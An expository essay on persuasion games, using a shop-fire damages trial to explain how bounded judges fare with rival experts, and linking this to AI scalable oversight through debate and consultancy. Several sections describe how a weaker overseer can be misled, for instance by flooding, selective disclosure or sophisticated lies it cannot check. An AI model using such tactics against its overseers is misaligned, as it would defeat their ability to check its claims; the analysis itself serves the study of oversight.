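# Limits of a bounded judge facing competing expert arguments

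## What is a bounded judge, and why hear rival experts?

A bounded judge is a decision-maker who hears arguments from better-informed people but has limited ability to absorb them, check them, or guess what they leave out. Examples include jurors listening to forensic accountants, patients choosing between surgeons, and regulators reading filings from the firms they regulate. The experts usually have a stake in the decision, and an old response is to let experts with opposed interests argue in front of the judge. Economists study such situations as persuasion games, Milgrom's (1981) term in *Good News and Bad News* for games in which interested parties try to sway a decision-maker by choosing what information to provide. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because AI systems may come to know more than the people supervising them. They call their problem scalable oversight, which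 *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as the question of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system.

Suppose a fire has destroyed a shop's stock, and the judge in a civil trial, who has no training in accounting, must set damages between $0 and $100,000. Two accountants who have gone through the books testify, and both know that the right figure is $60,000. The claimant's accountant gains more as the award rises, and the defendant's gains more as it falls.

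The judge is whoever decides after hearing the arguments, whether a person, a panel or a computer program. Each accountant is an advocate, an informed party who argues for one answer and gains if the judge picks it (work on AI calls advocates debaters). The full-information decision is what the judge would decide after learning and understanding everything the advocates know, which here is 60. That decision may still differ from the truth. If the fire also burned a ledger that neither accountant ever saw, for example, no argument between them could correct an error that resulted from its loss.

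A verifiable statement may be vague or incomplete, but it can't be false, because the judge can confirm it. "The loss was at least 40", with receipts that add up to 40, is verifiable even if the loss was 60. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose diamond weighs one ounce. Without lying, the seller can claim that it weighs at least half an ounce, or say nothing. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world isn't verifiable, because nobody can say exactly what "best" would mean.

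### Unravelling: when one advocate is enough

If advocates can make only verifiable statements, the judge may not need two of them. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, a whole number from 0 to 10, and can prove it at no cost. The buyer starts out thinking each number equally likely, so if every seller kept quiet, the buyer would expect a 5 and pay accordingly. A seller with a 6 or better would therefore gain by proving it. Once those sellers speak up, silence implies a quality from 0 to 5, which averages 2.5, so sellers with a 3, 4 or 5 also want to prove theirs. The average quality among silent sellers then falls to 1, so the seller with a 2 speaks, and then to one half, so the seller with a 1 speaks. Only the seller with a 0 has nothing to gain by speaking, and a buyer who has followed the reasoning treats silence as a 0. Economists call this unravelling.

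The same logic applies to vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller labels a box that could hold 0 to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. The buyer gives every statement the worst reading it allows. If only the claimant's accountant testified at the trial, and proved a loss of at least 40, a judge who reasoned this way would award 40, so the accountant, expecting this, would prove 60 instead.

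Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, and so has about as strong a motive to mislead as a seller could have. There is no rival to expose what the seller hides, so only the buyer's suspicion pushes the seller to disclose it.

Milgrom proves the general version with a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them. Write θ for the product's quality, x for the salesman's data and r(x) for the report. Reporting everything is always an option, so whatever the salesman chooses to report must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the complete data would:

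E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x.

But a buyer who understands how the salesman picks reports makes estimates that are right on average, and so both sides of the inequality average out to the same number, the buyer's original expectation E[θ]. If one quantity never falls below another and the two have the same average, they have to be equal. The report therefore hides nothing that matters for the purchase. (There is also an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores the salesman and the salesman, expecting this, says nothing useful. Milgrom excludes it by requiring the buyer to act on whatever a report shows.)

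### What unravelling asks of the judge

The buyer in this story starts out ignorant but isn't bounded. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result and say they are often strong. Several concern the market, such as free disclosure and a single agreed scale of quality. The assumptions that carry over to a courtroom are those about the buyer. The judge has to know what the advocate knows and wants, and draw the right conclusion from silence.

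Even a judge who reasons perfectly can be badly misled when unsure what the advocate knows. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality test sometimes comes back inconclusive. The seller announces good results and stays quiet about bad ones, and the buyer can't tell a bad result from no result. If the seller in the 0-to-10 example has a result only half of the time, sellers with a proven 5 or better disclose it. The silent sellers are those who know nothing, whose goods are worth 5 on average, and those hiding a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Together their goods are worth about 4 on average, so a seller who knows the product is a 0 gets the price of a 4, even though the buyer has made no error. Milgrom's model avoids the problem by assuming that the buyer can confirm the statement "I have reported everything I know", but probably few real judges could.

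Sellers also have innocent reasons for silence. Dranove and Jin explain that when proof costs money, only sellers above some threshold of quality provide it. A buyer who assumed that every silent seller was the worst possible would therefore be too harsh.

The judge needs to know what the advocate wants because "the worst reading" means the worst one for that advocate. Say an accountant proves that the loss lies between 40 and 75. The worst reading is 40 if the accountant works for the claimant and 75 if the accountant works for the defendant. A judge who doesn't know which side is paying the accountant can't narrow the range.

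People seem to trust silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders with different beliefs withheld to different degrees, which suggests they withheld information because they expected to gain from it. For example, if a buyer keeps assuming that silence means a 5, sellers with a 0 to 4 keep quiet. Their goods are worth 2 on average, so the buyer overpays by 3. Outside the laboratory, Dranove and Jin note that restaurants have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until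 regulation forced them to, and they suspect that patients stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average whether or not it publishes its scores.

### Attention, checking and inference

Such failures come from at least three separate limits, though it's easy to lump them together as a judge's lack of sophistication. The distinction Dranove and Jin draw among buyers also applies to judges. Some buyers pay no attention to the available information, some pay attention but don't understand it, and some draw naive conclusions when a seller discloses nothing.

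A judge with limited attention cannot take in all the evidence. Suppose the claimant's accountant files 400 invoices on the morning of the hearing and the judge has time to read ten. Milgrom also models this limit, using a buyer who can absorb only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. The salesman does not fool the buyer, who reasons as well as before. But the buyer still ends up knowing less than the salesman, and for that reason alone the decision can differ from the one the buyer would make with full information.

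A limit of checking means that the judge cannot tell a valid step from an invalid one. Suppose the defendant's accountant marks the stock down for age when it was already marked down in the shop's own books. The judge may read every line of the calculation and still not see that it subtracts the same loss twice. This limit also affects which statements count as verifiable, because that depends on who is checking. Grossman remarks that a patient might need four years' worth of medical school to follow a doctor's explanation of a contribution to the study of ulcers. Another doctor could perhaps confirm the claim quickly, but the patient cannot verify it, so unravelling does not apply in the patient's case.

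Grossman offers a way around this problem in some markets. A buyer who can't assess how well a car is built can still notice when it breaks down, so a guarantee against breakdown can stand in for proof of quality. This works only if some later event reveals the truth cheaply and the seller can be made to pay when it happens. A court that sets damages once, from the records of a shop that has burned down, can't rely on such a guarantee because no later event will show whether the amount was right.

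A limit of inference means the judge does not ask why something is missing. The claimant's accountant correctly lists everything the fire destroyed, with receipts, for a total of 75, but leaves out the 15 the shop received for selling the damaged goods. A judge with this limit could read the whole list, check every entry, and award 75.

In one sentence about AI, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the limits of both checking and attention: a human judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie, or a debate may grow too long for a human to follow. These limits need different remedies. Another week would help the judge with the 400 invoices but do very little about the double subtraction. A standing instruction to ask what each side has left out might bring up the sale of damaged goods, but it wouldn't help with the invoices.

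A rival expert could in principle help with all of it. The defendant's accountant has every reason to mention the 15 from the damaged goods and to pick out the invoices that hurt the claimant's case, and the claimant's accountant has as much reason to object to the double subtraction. Some theory supports this basic case for hearing rivals. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the judge's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. But their result is for verifiable information, and the objection to the double subtraction is itself an argument about accounting, to which the defendant's accountant will have a reply. A judge who couldn't check the original step may be no better at checking the objection.

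### One advocate or two, and how to score the result

Measuring what a second advocate adds requires a comparison in which the judge hears only one. AI researchers call this setup consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* credits the design to Michael and colleagues (2023) and describes it as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions, whereas in debate two models argue for opposing answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives a typical format. The consultant argues for or against a factual claim, answers the judge's questions, and then offers final evidence. The judge records a verdict before and after the exchange.

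In the usual version of consultancy, the experimenter decides which answer the consultant must defend, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the consultant is correct in 50% of cases by design. A judge who always agrees with the consultant will therefore be right half the time, even if that judge would have scored 65% alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse, and prefers open consultancy, where the consultant need not argue for a falsehood. A judge who always defers to an open consultant that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time. So a reported advantage of debate over consultancy means rather little unless we know which version was used.

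Two yardsticks are more stable. One is how well the judge does alone, either before hearing anyone or after seeing a proposed answer without any argument for it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) applies this yardstick to consultancy, in which judges hear a single expert, and finds no improvement. Accuracy was 51.25% before the judges heard the expert and 48.75% after, a difference that could easily be noise. The other yardstick is the full-information decision. Experimenters can usually apply it only by choosing questions whose answers they already know, which a court or a supervisor of advanced AI can't do.

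The two can give quite different impressions of the same result. Suppose a judge scores 55% alone and 70% after a debate, and the advocates know enough to settle every question. The debate has added 15 points and closed a third of the gap, but the judge still gets three questions in ten wrong. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%, so a judge who scores 55% alone knows very little, and 70% is less impressive than it sounds. A judge with a firm misconception can even start below 50%.

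In the damages case, the natural measure of error is the award's distance from 60. A judge who knows nothing and awards 50 is off by 10. If the claimant's accountant testifies alone and persuades the judge to award 75, the error grows to 15, and the judge would have done better to hear no one.

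## When does rivalry protect a judge who takes statements at face value?

Unravelling depends on the judge being suspicious of silence, so it can't protect one who takes statements at face value. Competition can replace that suspicion when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Milgrom and Roberts found that it can also do so when the judge aims to advance the parties' own welfare. In other cases, competition alone isn't generally enough.

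### One dissatisfied party is enough

In the model, several parties know the facts, which we can call x. Each gives the judge a verifiable report, and the judge puts the reports together and decides. Write d*(x) for the full-information decision. The judge needs only one skill, which is to choose d*(x) after seeing a proof of exactly x. What the judge does with vaguer reports can be as foolish as you like. The condition on the parties is:

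for every x, and every decision d other than d*(x), at least one party prefers d*(x) to d.

Suppose the parties' reports lead to a wrong decision d in equilibrium, meaning that no party could gain by changing its report. By the condition, some party prefers d*(x) to d. That party can prove x. Everyone else's report is true, so nothing the judge has heard contradicts the proof, and the judge switches to d*(x). The party therefore gains by changing its report, which contradicts the supposition, so no equilibrium leads to a wrong decision.

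Suppose the true loss in a second shop fire was $40,000. The claimant's accountant proves that stock worth $70,000 was in the shop that night, but doesn't mention that firefighters carried out $30,000 of it undamaged. A judge who takes this at face value leans towards awarding $70,000. The defendant's accountant would prefer an award of $40,000, so proves that this was the true loss, and the judge awards it. If the judge had been leaning towards $20,000, the claimant's accountant would have supplied the same proof. Whenever the judge leans towards an amount other than $40,000, one of the two accountants has a reason to prove the true loss.

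The judge in this example doesn't know which accountant works for whom or what either might be hiding, and may have started with an unreasonable opinion of the stock's value. If the claimant's accountant had testified alone, this credulous judge would have awarded 70. A sceptical judge who knew what information the accountant had and what the accountant wanted would have awarded 40 without hearing a rival. The second accountant therefore lowers the credulous judge's award by 30 but doesn't change the sceptical judge's.

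Opposed interests on the main question don't always satisfy the condition. Suppose the defendant had been selling the shop stock off the books, and the judge must also decide whether to alert the tax office. The accountants still fight over the damages, but both sides prefer that the judge never hear about the unrecorded sales. "Award 40 and alert nobody" is then a wrong decision that no party wants to correct.

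The condition can also hold among parties who aren't enemies. An executor may want to divide an estate to maximise the heirs' combined benefit. Any worse division lowers the total, so it leaves at least one heir with less than the best one would, and that heir has a reason to bring out the facts.

### What each assumption contributes

Because statements can't be false, the judge never has to choose between them. The judge can believe both "at least 40" and "at most 75", for example. If the accountants could lie, one would say 90 and the other 10. The judge couldn't believe both, and a credulous judge has no way to decide whom to believe.

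Rivalry protects the judge only if each side has someone who knows the facts. If only the claimant's accountant knows about the stock the firefighters saved, the defendant would benefit from proving 40 but can't, and the award stays at 70.

Proof must also be free, or at least cheap. If reconstructing the accounts would cost the defendant 35 and save only 30, the defendant keeps quiet. More generally, an overstatement can go unchallenged if it is smaller than the defendant's cost of disproving it.

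The judge must also understand a proof once someone shows it. A weak judge breaks this assumption, which weakens the others too. Say the proof of 40 depends on a method of valuing part-used stock that the judge can't follow. Presenting the proof changes nothing, so the defendant has no reason to pay for it. The claimant's accountant can also present a bad valuation that the judge can't tell from a good one, so false statements become possible again. The dissatisfied party still wants to correct the error but has no way to do so.

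Cross-examination and opposing testimony only sometimes help real jurors see flaws in scientific evidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

### Less proof, selected proof and unequal knowledge

Economists have relaxed some of these assumptions with fair success. *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) showed that full revelation is possible in equilibrium even when the parties can prove very little and the assumptions about their preferences are weak. Lipman and Seppi had in mind trials, advertising, lobbying and political debates. They then looked for rules of inference that lead to full and correct conclusions even if the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies (*Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, 1995). They found that surprisingly little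 provability is needed when the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict.

It's easier to see how this could be so if we separate proving the truth from disproving an exaggeration. Suppose the court accepts the claimant's figure unless the defendant shows that it is too high, in which case the claimant gets nothing. The defendant can't prove that the loss was 40, but has a delivery note showing that some of the listed stock was in another shop, which is enough to sink a claim of 70. Expecting this, the claimant's accountant says 40, which no true evidence can contradict. If the defendant can disprove only figures above 50, the accountant says 50 and the judge is off by 10. What matters under this rule is how small an exaggeration the rival can expose. (The rule is harsh on honest mistakes, since a claimant whose accountant says 41 by a slip might lose everything.)

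Another complication is that parties often create evidence as well as disclose it. They commission tests, then show the court only the ones they like. A jury that takes evidence at face value considers the tests it sees and doesn't account for those withheld. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) cites Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), on naive juries and selectively produced evidence, and Milgrom and Roberts for the claim that an unsophisticated decision-maker can still reach a fully informed decision if the litigants are opposed enough.

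A small contest gives an idea of why selection on both sides can cancel out. Suppose that each test favours the claimant with probability p and the defendant with probability 1 − p, that every test costs c, and that the sum in dispute is V. The claimant runs m tests and the defendant n, each side shows only its favourable results, and the jury awards the claimant the fraction of the displayed results that favour the claimant. On average that fraction is

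pm / (pm + (1 − p)n).

Each side keeps testing until the gain from one more test equals its cost. For the claimant this means V·p(1 − p)·n / (pm + (1 − p)n)² = c. The defendant's condition is the same except that the numerator has m in place of n, so m = n and the jury's fraction equals p. For example, if p is 0.4 and both sides run 20 tests, the claimant displays 8 results and the defendant 12, and the naive jury awards 40% of the sum, the same share it would have awarded after seeing all 40 tests.

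This result depends on both sides making equal effort. If the claimant can afford only 10 tests, the jury sees 4 results against 12 and awards 25%. The jury can't detect the difference in effort, because all 16 results are genuine.

A credulous judge is at a greater disadvantage when the experts are unequally informed. Suppose the loss was either high or low, with equal probability. The claimant's accountant has proof of the truth 80% of the time, the defendant's accountant only 20% of the time, and each speaks only when the proof helps their side. If both stay silent, a judge who understands the situation should suspect a low loss, because the claimant's accountant would probably have proved a high one. A low loss is then 80% likely, and a judge who acts on that is wrong in 10% of all cases. A judge who takes statements at face value learns nothing from the silence, has to guess, and is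 wrong in 25% of all cases. Shin's 1998 work on unequally informed parties concerns disputes of this kind. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) lists it among the studies where competition increases disclosure. Competition helps in the example, since half of all cases end in a proof, but the judge has to read silence correctly to get the rest of the benefit. Milgrom and Roberts likewise concluded that, outside their favourable cases, only competition and sophisticated scepticism together are sufficient.

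### Competing experts before lay jurors

In *Nothing But the Truth*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) tested what happens when experts can lie, in a laboratory experiment with 324 students. The students acted as jurors and answered two-choice problems from the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions test. They had 60 seconds for each problem, earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one. A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenters picked two students as experts for each problem, showed them the correct answer, and let each announce "a" or "b".

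One expert earned 50 cents for every juror who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every juror who got it wrong. The other expert had the reverse incentives. The jurors knew this, but didn't know which expert was which. In theory they should have ignored both. If the experts disagree, a juror can't tell which one to trust, and if they agree, they might both be lying.

In some groups, experts also paid a fine for every false statement. In others, the experimenters checked the experts' statements, always or half of the time, and silently replaced false ones with the truth before the jurors heard them. In two further groups, each expert had three chances to argue by giving reasons, which they chose from a menu of good and bad ones or wrote themselves, and the jurors then read the transcript. The changes below are in percentage points.

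| Condition | Expert tells the truth (compared with competition alone) | Juror answers correctly (compared with no experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 (not significant) |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 | +51 |
| $5 fine for lying | +45 | +50 |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 | +56 |
| Check half of the time | +5 (not significant) | +23 |
| Check half of the time, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 |
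| Check every time | +22 (not significant) | +54 |
| Check every time, $1 fine if caught | +46 | +58 |
| Free exchange of reasons | −11 (not significant) | +44 |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition alone induces enough truth-telling to improve jurors' decisions, but the evidence is weak. The interval around the 14-point gain runs from just below zero to 28, and the jurors' earnings didn't rise significantly. The benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth, where jurors were 37 points more likely to answer correctly. Jurors seem to have assumed that experts who agree must be right. This nearly always worked, since both experts lied on only two occasions, but it depended on some experts telling the truth against their own financial interest. The theory gives no reason to expect them to do that, and it's doubtful that they would with a large damages award at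 stake.

Fines had a much bigger effect, and truthfulness did not differ significantly between the $1, $5 and $15 fines. A $1 fine shouldn't have been enough to stop every profitable lie, since an expert who fooled all of the usual 11 jurors earned $5.50. But Boudreau and McCubbins point out that lying about an easy problem brings little profit, because most jurors will get the answer anyway, so even a small fine outweighs the gain.

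Checking without a fine did not make the experts significantly more honest. The jurors still improved, presumably because the experimenters were correcting the testimony. Fining those caught lying made the experts much more truthful, even when the experimenters checked only half the time.

A penalty for lying can therefore partly substitute for the verifiability that Milgrom and Roberts rely on. But the experimenters could fine every liar because they already had the answers, and a court usually doesn't. If an accountant gains $30,000 from a lie and has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, the expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is above $300,000. The harder a falsehood is to detect, the larger the penalty must be, and no penalty is large enough to deter one that nobody can demonstrate afterwards.

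The groups that heard reasons are perhaps more informative about argument. The expert who gained from right answers always told the truth and the opponent always lied, so every juror got contradictory advice. The jurors still did 44 points better than the control group, and only the reasons can explain why they did so much better than jurors who heard bare statements. Boudreau and McCubbins had predicted improvement only where a reason was clear enough for jurors to check the answer themselves. School mathematics has many such reasons, since a student who can't solve an equation in a minute can often plug in a proposed solution and see that it works.

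The 2009 paper used the same experiments to examine who benefits. The students' SAT mathematics scores ran from 450, around the 27th percentile, to a perfect 800. With competing statements alone, the weaker students consistently did worse than the stronger ones. Fines, checks and exchanged reasons all closed that gap. They did less to close the gap between easy and difficult problems, and students who read the experts' reasons still did significantly worse on the difficult ones. So argument can make up for a modest lack of skill in the judge, at least on problems like these, but it is less able to make up for the difficulty of the question. None of the problems was nearly as far beyond the jurors as a forensic audit would be.

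### Advisers who commit before they know the facts

A commitment to disclose whatever is found can sometimes replace proof. For example, lobbyists might commission reports from climate scientists, choosing what to investigate before anyone knows the results and having no power to suppress them. Ravindran and Cui study such contests when the payoffs are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the judge draws correct conclusions from whatever the reports contain. They find that in most of these contests the whole truth comes out in every equilibrium. Either side can always commission a report that reveals everything, so neither will accept less than it would get from full disclosure. If leaving the judge partly informed favoured one side, the other would do better to reveal more.

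The fire case falls under an exception. Suppose the loss is either 20 or 60, equally likely, and the judge awards the expected loss. The award is 40 without an investigation, and it still averages 40 with a perfect investigation that reveals the actual loss. If the two rival accountants must choose their investigations before opening the books, neither gains on average from a good one, so both may commission useless reports. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, by contrast, the accountants have already seen the books, and whichever of them loses from an award of 40 will speak up. Ravindran and Cui also find that zero-sum competition can reduce the information the judge gets when the senders can choose only from a very limited set of independent tests.

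*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of commitment to conversations with AI advisers, without requiring zero-sum interests. Each AI company commits to a rule for how its model responds, in practice by releasing the model. The companies choose these rules expecting that the user will know them, talk to all of the models in the best possible way, and then act.

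Their main assumption is that some weighted average of the advisers' interests comes close to the user's own. Write u for the user's payoff from an action in a given state of the world, Uᵢ for adviser i's payoff, wᵢ for non-negative weights that add up to 1, and c for a constant. Then, for every action and every state,

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AI models, each sponsored by a drug company. Each model's objective favours better treatments but also its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, the favouritism averages out, and the average of the models' objectives matches the doctor's. None of the models has to be trustworthy, and the doctor doesn't need to know the weights in that average.

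The theorem needs one more condition, which holds if a perfectly aligned adviser, one with exactly the user's interests, could teach the user the best action. The proof starts from any equilibrium and supposes that one adviser switches to the rule a perfectly aligned adviser would use. The user would then learn the best action and take it, whichever adviser switched. Because the advisers are in equilibrium, none of them would gain from switching, which gives one inequality per adviser. Averaging these inequalities with the weights wᵢ turns the advisers' payoffs into the user's payoff, to within ε on each side of the inequality. So the user's payoff in equilibrium is at most 2ε below what it would be with a perfectly aligned adviser.

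This closely resembles Milgrom and Roberts's case of a judge who wants to advance the parties' welfare. If the user's payoff is exactly a weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, any outcome that is worse for the user is also worse for at least one adviser.

The two accountants don't satisfy the assumption. Their payoffs depend on the award and not on the true loss, so no average of them can resemble the payoff of a judge who wants the award to match the loss. If the judge's payoff runs from 1 for a perfect award to 0 for one that is off by 100, an award of 0 is worth 1 to the judge if nothing burned and 0 if everything did, while any average of the accountants' payoffs is the same in both cases. That makes ε at least one half, so any result satisfies the guarantee of coming within 2ε of the best possible one. Pure opponents can protect a judge who can verify what they prove, but this theorem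 doesn't help a judge who has to rely on their having some stake in the right answer.

A bias that all the advisers share doesn't average out either. If every medical model's sponsor gains 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes any drug instead of exercise, every weighted average has the same tilt, and recruiting more drug companies won't remove it. Collina and colleagues tested whether averages do better than individual advisers. They had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios from one prompt, which stood in for the human, and from 100 rephrasings of it, which stood in for the advisers. The best weighted average was substantially closer to the "human" than the best single adviser was. But rephrasings of one prompt probably err in scattered directions, which is the easy case for averaging. A comparison with real people's answers to opinion surveys also favoured the averages, and is better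 evidence for that reason.

The theorem also relies on strong assumptions about the user, who must know every adviser's rule and respond optimally to all of them. A second version allows a less than perfectly rational user, who honestly reports current estimates during the conversation and then chooses at random, with better-looking actions more likely. The parameter λ measures how strongly the choice favours those actions. The guarantee then weakens by a further amount δ, which Collina and colleagues bound by e^(4λη) − 1, where η is the largest error left in the user's estimates after a conversation with a well-behaved adviser. With two possible actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, λ = 10 keeps the loss from random choice below about 0.07. If η is 0.001, δ is at most about 0.04, but if η is 0.01, the bound rises to 0.49 and most of the guarantee is lost. This version relaxes only how the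 user chooses. The estimates must still be the correct inference from everything the advisers have said, so the result doesn't cover a judge who takes statements at face value.

A third version may suit a weaker user better. The user tries out each adviser, works out how good the resulting decisions are on average, and then uses only the best one. A company can then influence the user's decisions only if its adviser is chosen. Collina and colleagues prove that in equilibrium the user does about as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, without further assumptions about who knows what. In simulations of a simple version of this game, users always did at least as well as the theory predicted. The user doesn't have to follow the advisers' arguments, but must be able to tell during the trial how good the decisions were.

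## What happens when the judge can attend to only part of what is said?

Even a perfect proof is no help to a judge who doesn't read it. Suppose the claimant's accountant in the fire case files 200 claims about the stock. All but one are true, and the award depends on the false one. The judge would recognise it as false on reading it, but has time to read only ten claims. Ten claims picked at random have a 5% chance of including the false one, and the judge would have to read 100 for an even chance. The accountant can cut the 5% chance to 2.5% by adding another 200 claims that are true but trivial. This tactic, called flooding, requires no additional false claims.

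The odds also depend on who picks the ten claims. The judge never sees the false one if the claimant's accountant picks them, but needs to read only one claim if the defendant's accountant knows the books and can point to the error. A rival's guidance is less useful when the decision depends on the balance of many true facts, because each side will pick the facts that suit it and the judge has to decide from a small and lopsided sample.

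### Two reports out of five

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out how well a judge can do with such a sample. Their model is abstract, but it fits a second dispute about the shop. The insurer refuses to pay, arguing that the owner was usually careless with flammable stock. An inspector visited the shop every day from Monday to Friday and wrote a report on each visit. Each report is equally likely to favour the owner or the insurer, regardless of what the others found, and the owner should win if at least three reports favour the owner. Both sides have read all five, but the judge has read none and has time for only two. Neither side can forge a report, and each shows only reports that help its own case.

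The five reports can come out in 32 equally likely ways, so we can measure a procedure by how many of these let the wrong side win. A judge who could read three reports would make no errors, because the judge could ask the owner for three favourable ones and see whether the owner had them.

Suppose only the owner speaks and shows two reports. If the judge accepts any two favourable reports, the owner wrongly wins in all ten cases where exactly two are favourable. The judge can do better by requiring both to come from Monday to Wednesday or both from Thursday and Friday. An owner with three favourable reports always has such a pair, so never loses unfairly. An owner with only two has such a pair in four of the ten cases, and these are the only errors.

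If each side simultaneously chooses one report to show, the best rule makes five errors on average across the 32 cases, which is worse than hearing only the owner. In ten of those cases, the outcome depends on each side guessing what the other will show, and the wrong side wins half the time.

If the owner goes first and the insurer replies, the minimum falls to three. One rule that achieves it is the following.

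| Owner shows the report for | Insurer wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

An owner with good reports for Monday, Tuesday and Friday can win by showing Monday's, because the insurer has no bad report for Tuesday. The owner wrongly wins when the only good reports are for Monday and Tuesday, or for Wednesday and Thursday, and wrongly loses when the good reports are for Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

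Oddly, equally informative reports don't make equally good replies under this rule. Suppose the owner shows Monday's report and the insurer replies with Wednesday's. On those two reports alone, the score would be one-all and the owner's chance of deserving to win would be 50%. But the insurer knew that Tuesday's report would have won and didn't produce it, so the judge can infer, without reading it, that Tuesday's report favours the owner. That makes the score two to one and raises the owner's chance to 75%.

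The owner also wins if the reports change places, with the owner showing Wednesday's and the insurer replying with Monday's, because the insurer could have won only by replying with Thursday's. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule includes a pair like this, where neither report is a good enough answer to the other.

A judge who only counted reports would learn almost nothing from the same debate. Unless all five reports agree, each side can show one that supports it, and the judge has to guess. Such a judge would make 15 errors on average, compared with 16 for a judge who hears nobody.

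People seem to take a reply that uses a distant example as a concession about the nearer ones. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students in Tel Aviv which of two expert reports would best answer a report about Tuesday's television programmes, and 69% chose Wednesday's over Thursday's. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they describe a similar question about a band. One friend praises the musician on the far left, and about 66% of students thought it more persuasive to criticise the musician next to him than the one standing fourth from the left. But these were small classroom surveys about which argument to use, and they don't show whether listeners who follow this instinct decide correctly.

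The instinct is also much cruder than the best rule. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that real rules have to be easy to put into words, such as "answer a report from Monday to Wednesday with another from Monday to Wednesday, and one from Thursday or Friday with the other". With that rule the judge makes seven errors, compared with only four when the owner speaks alone and the same two groups of days are used. So under a tight limit on attention, a second advocate prevents at most one error in 32, and with a rule that people could remember, the second advocate leads to more errors.

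### When reading costs effort

A fixed limit of two reports is rather artificial, since most judges can read more if they think it worth the trouble. Jain and Whitmeyer (2020), in *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, study a judge who decides how closely to read. Their example is a doctor choosing between two drugs. Each drug is good with probability μ, independently of the other. Each company wants the doctor to choose its drug and, before knowing the drug's quality, decides how much its published data will reveal. The companies can't falsify anything. The doctor starts with one company's data, reads it as carefully as seems worthwhile, and then decides whether to look at the other's.

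If x is the doctor's estimate, after reading, of the probability that a drug is good, the cost of reading is

k × the average of (x − μ)².

Reading that could move the estimate further from its starting point therefore costs more, and k measures how burdensome the doctor finds it.

Jain and Whitmeyer find that a doctor's dislike of reading can lead companies to hide less. Full disclosure by both companies is an equilibrium if and only if k is above 1/2 and μ lies between 1/(4k) and 1 − 1/(4k). With k = 1, for example, μ has to be between 25% and 75%.

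To see why, suppose first that reading takes no effort and both companies disclose everything. The doctor reads about one drug, learns that it is bad, and prescribes the other without reading about it. The first company would have done better to report its bad result slightly less clearly. The doctor would then have thought its drug might still be good, read about the rival's as well, and returned to the first if the rival's was bad too. So full disclosure isn't an equilibrium when reading takes no effort.

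When reading takes effort, the small chance that the second drug is better isn't worth checking. In the range where full disclosure works, the doctor reads about only one drug and doesn't learn even that drug's quality for certain. If the first company the doctor visits hides something, the doctor can read the other company's data instead and choose just as well, so a company gains nothing by withholding its own.

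*Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021), a revised version of the paper, compares the resulting decisions. When each drug has an even chance of being good, a fully informed doctor would choose a good drug 75% of the time. If reading takes no effort and the companies announce in advance how much they will disclose, the figure falls to two thirds, because the companies hold something back. If reading takes effort and the companies disclose everything, the figure is 1/2 + 1/(8k), where k is higher when reading takes more effort. This is about 71% for k = 0.6, 62.5% for k = 1 and 52.5% for k = 5.

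The doctor therefore chooses better when reading takes effort than when it doesn't, but only for k between 1/2 and 3/4. Above 3/4, the companies still publish everything, but the doctor uses too little of it. Subtracting the effort of reading leaves the doctor with a payoff of 1/2 + 1/(16k). This is at most 0.625 for these values of k, below the two thirds the doctor gets when reading takes no effort. However, Jain and Whitmeyer show that when full disclosure is an equilibrium, the doctor is strictly better off with competing companies than with only one company providing information.

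There is also always a bad equilibrium, in which the doctor expects nothing useful from either company and doesn't look, so neither company gains by publishing anything.

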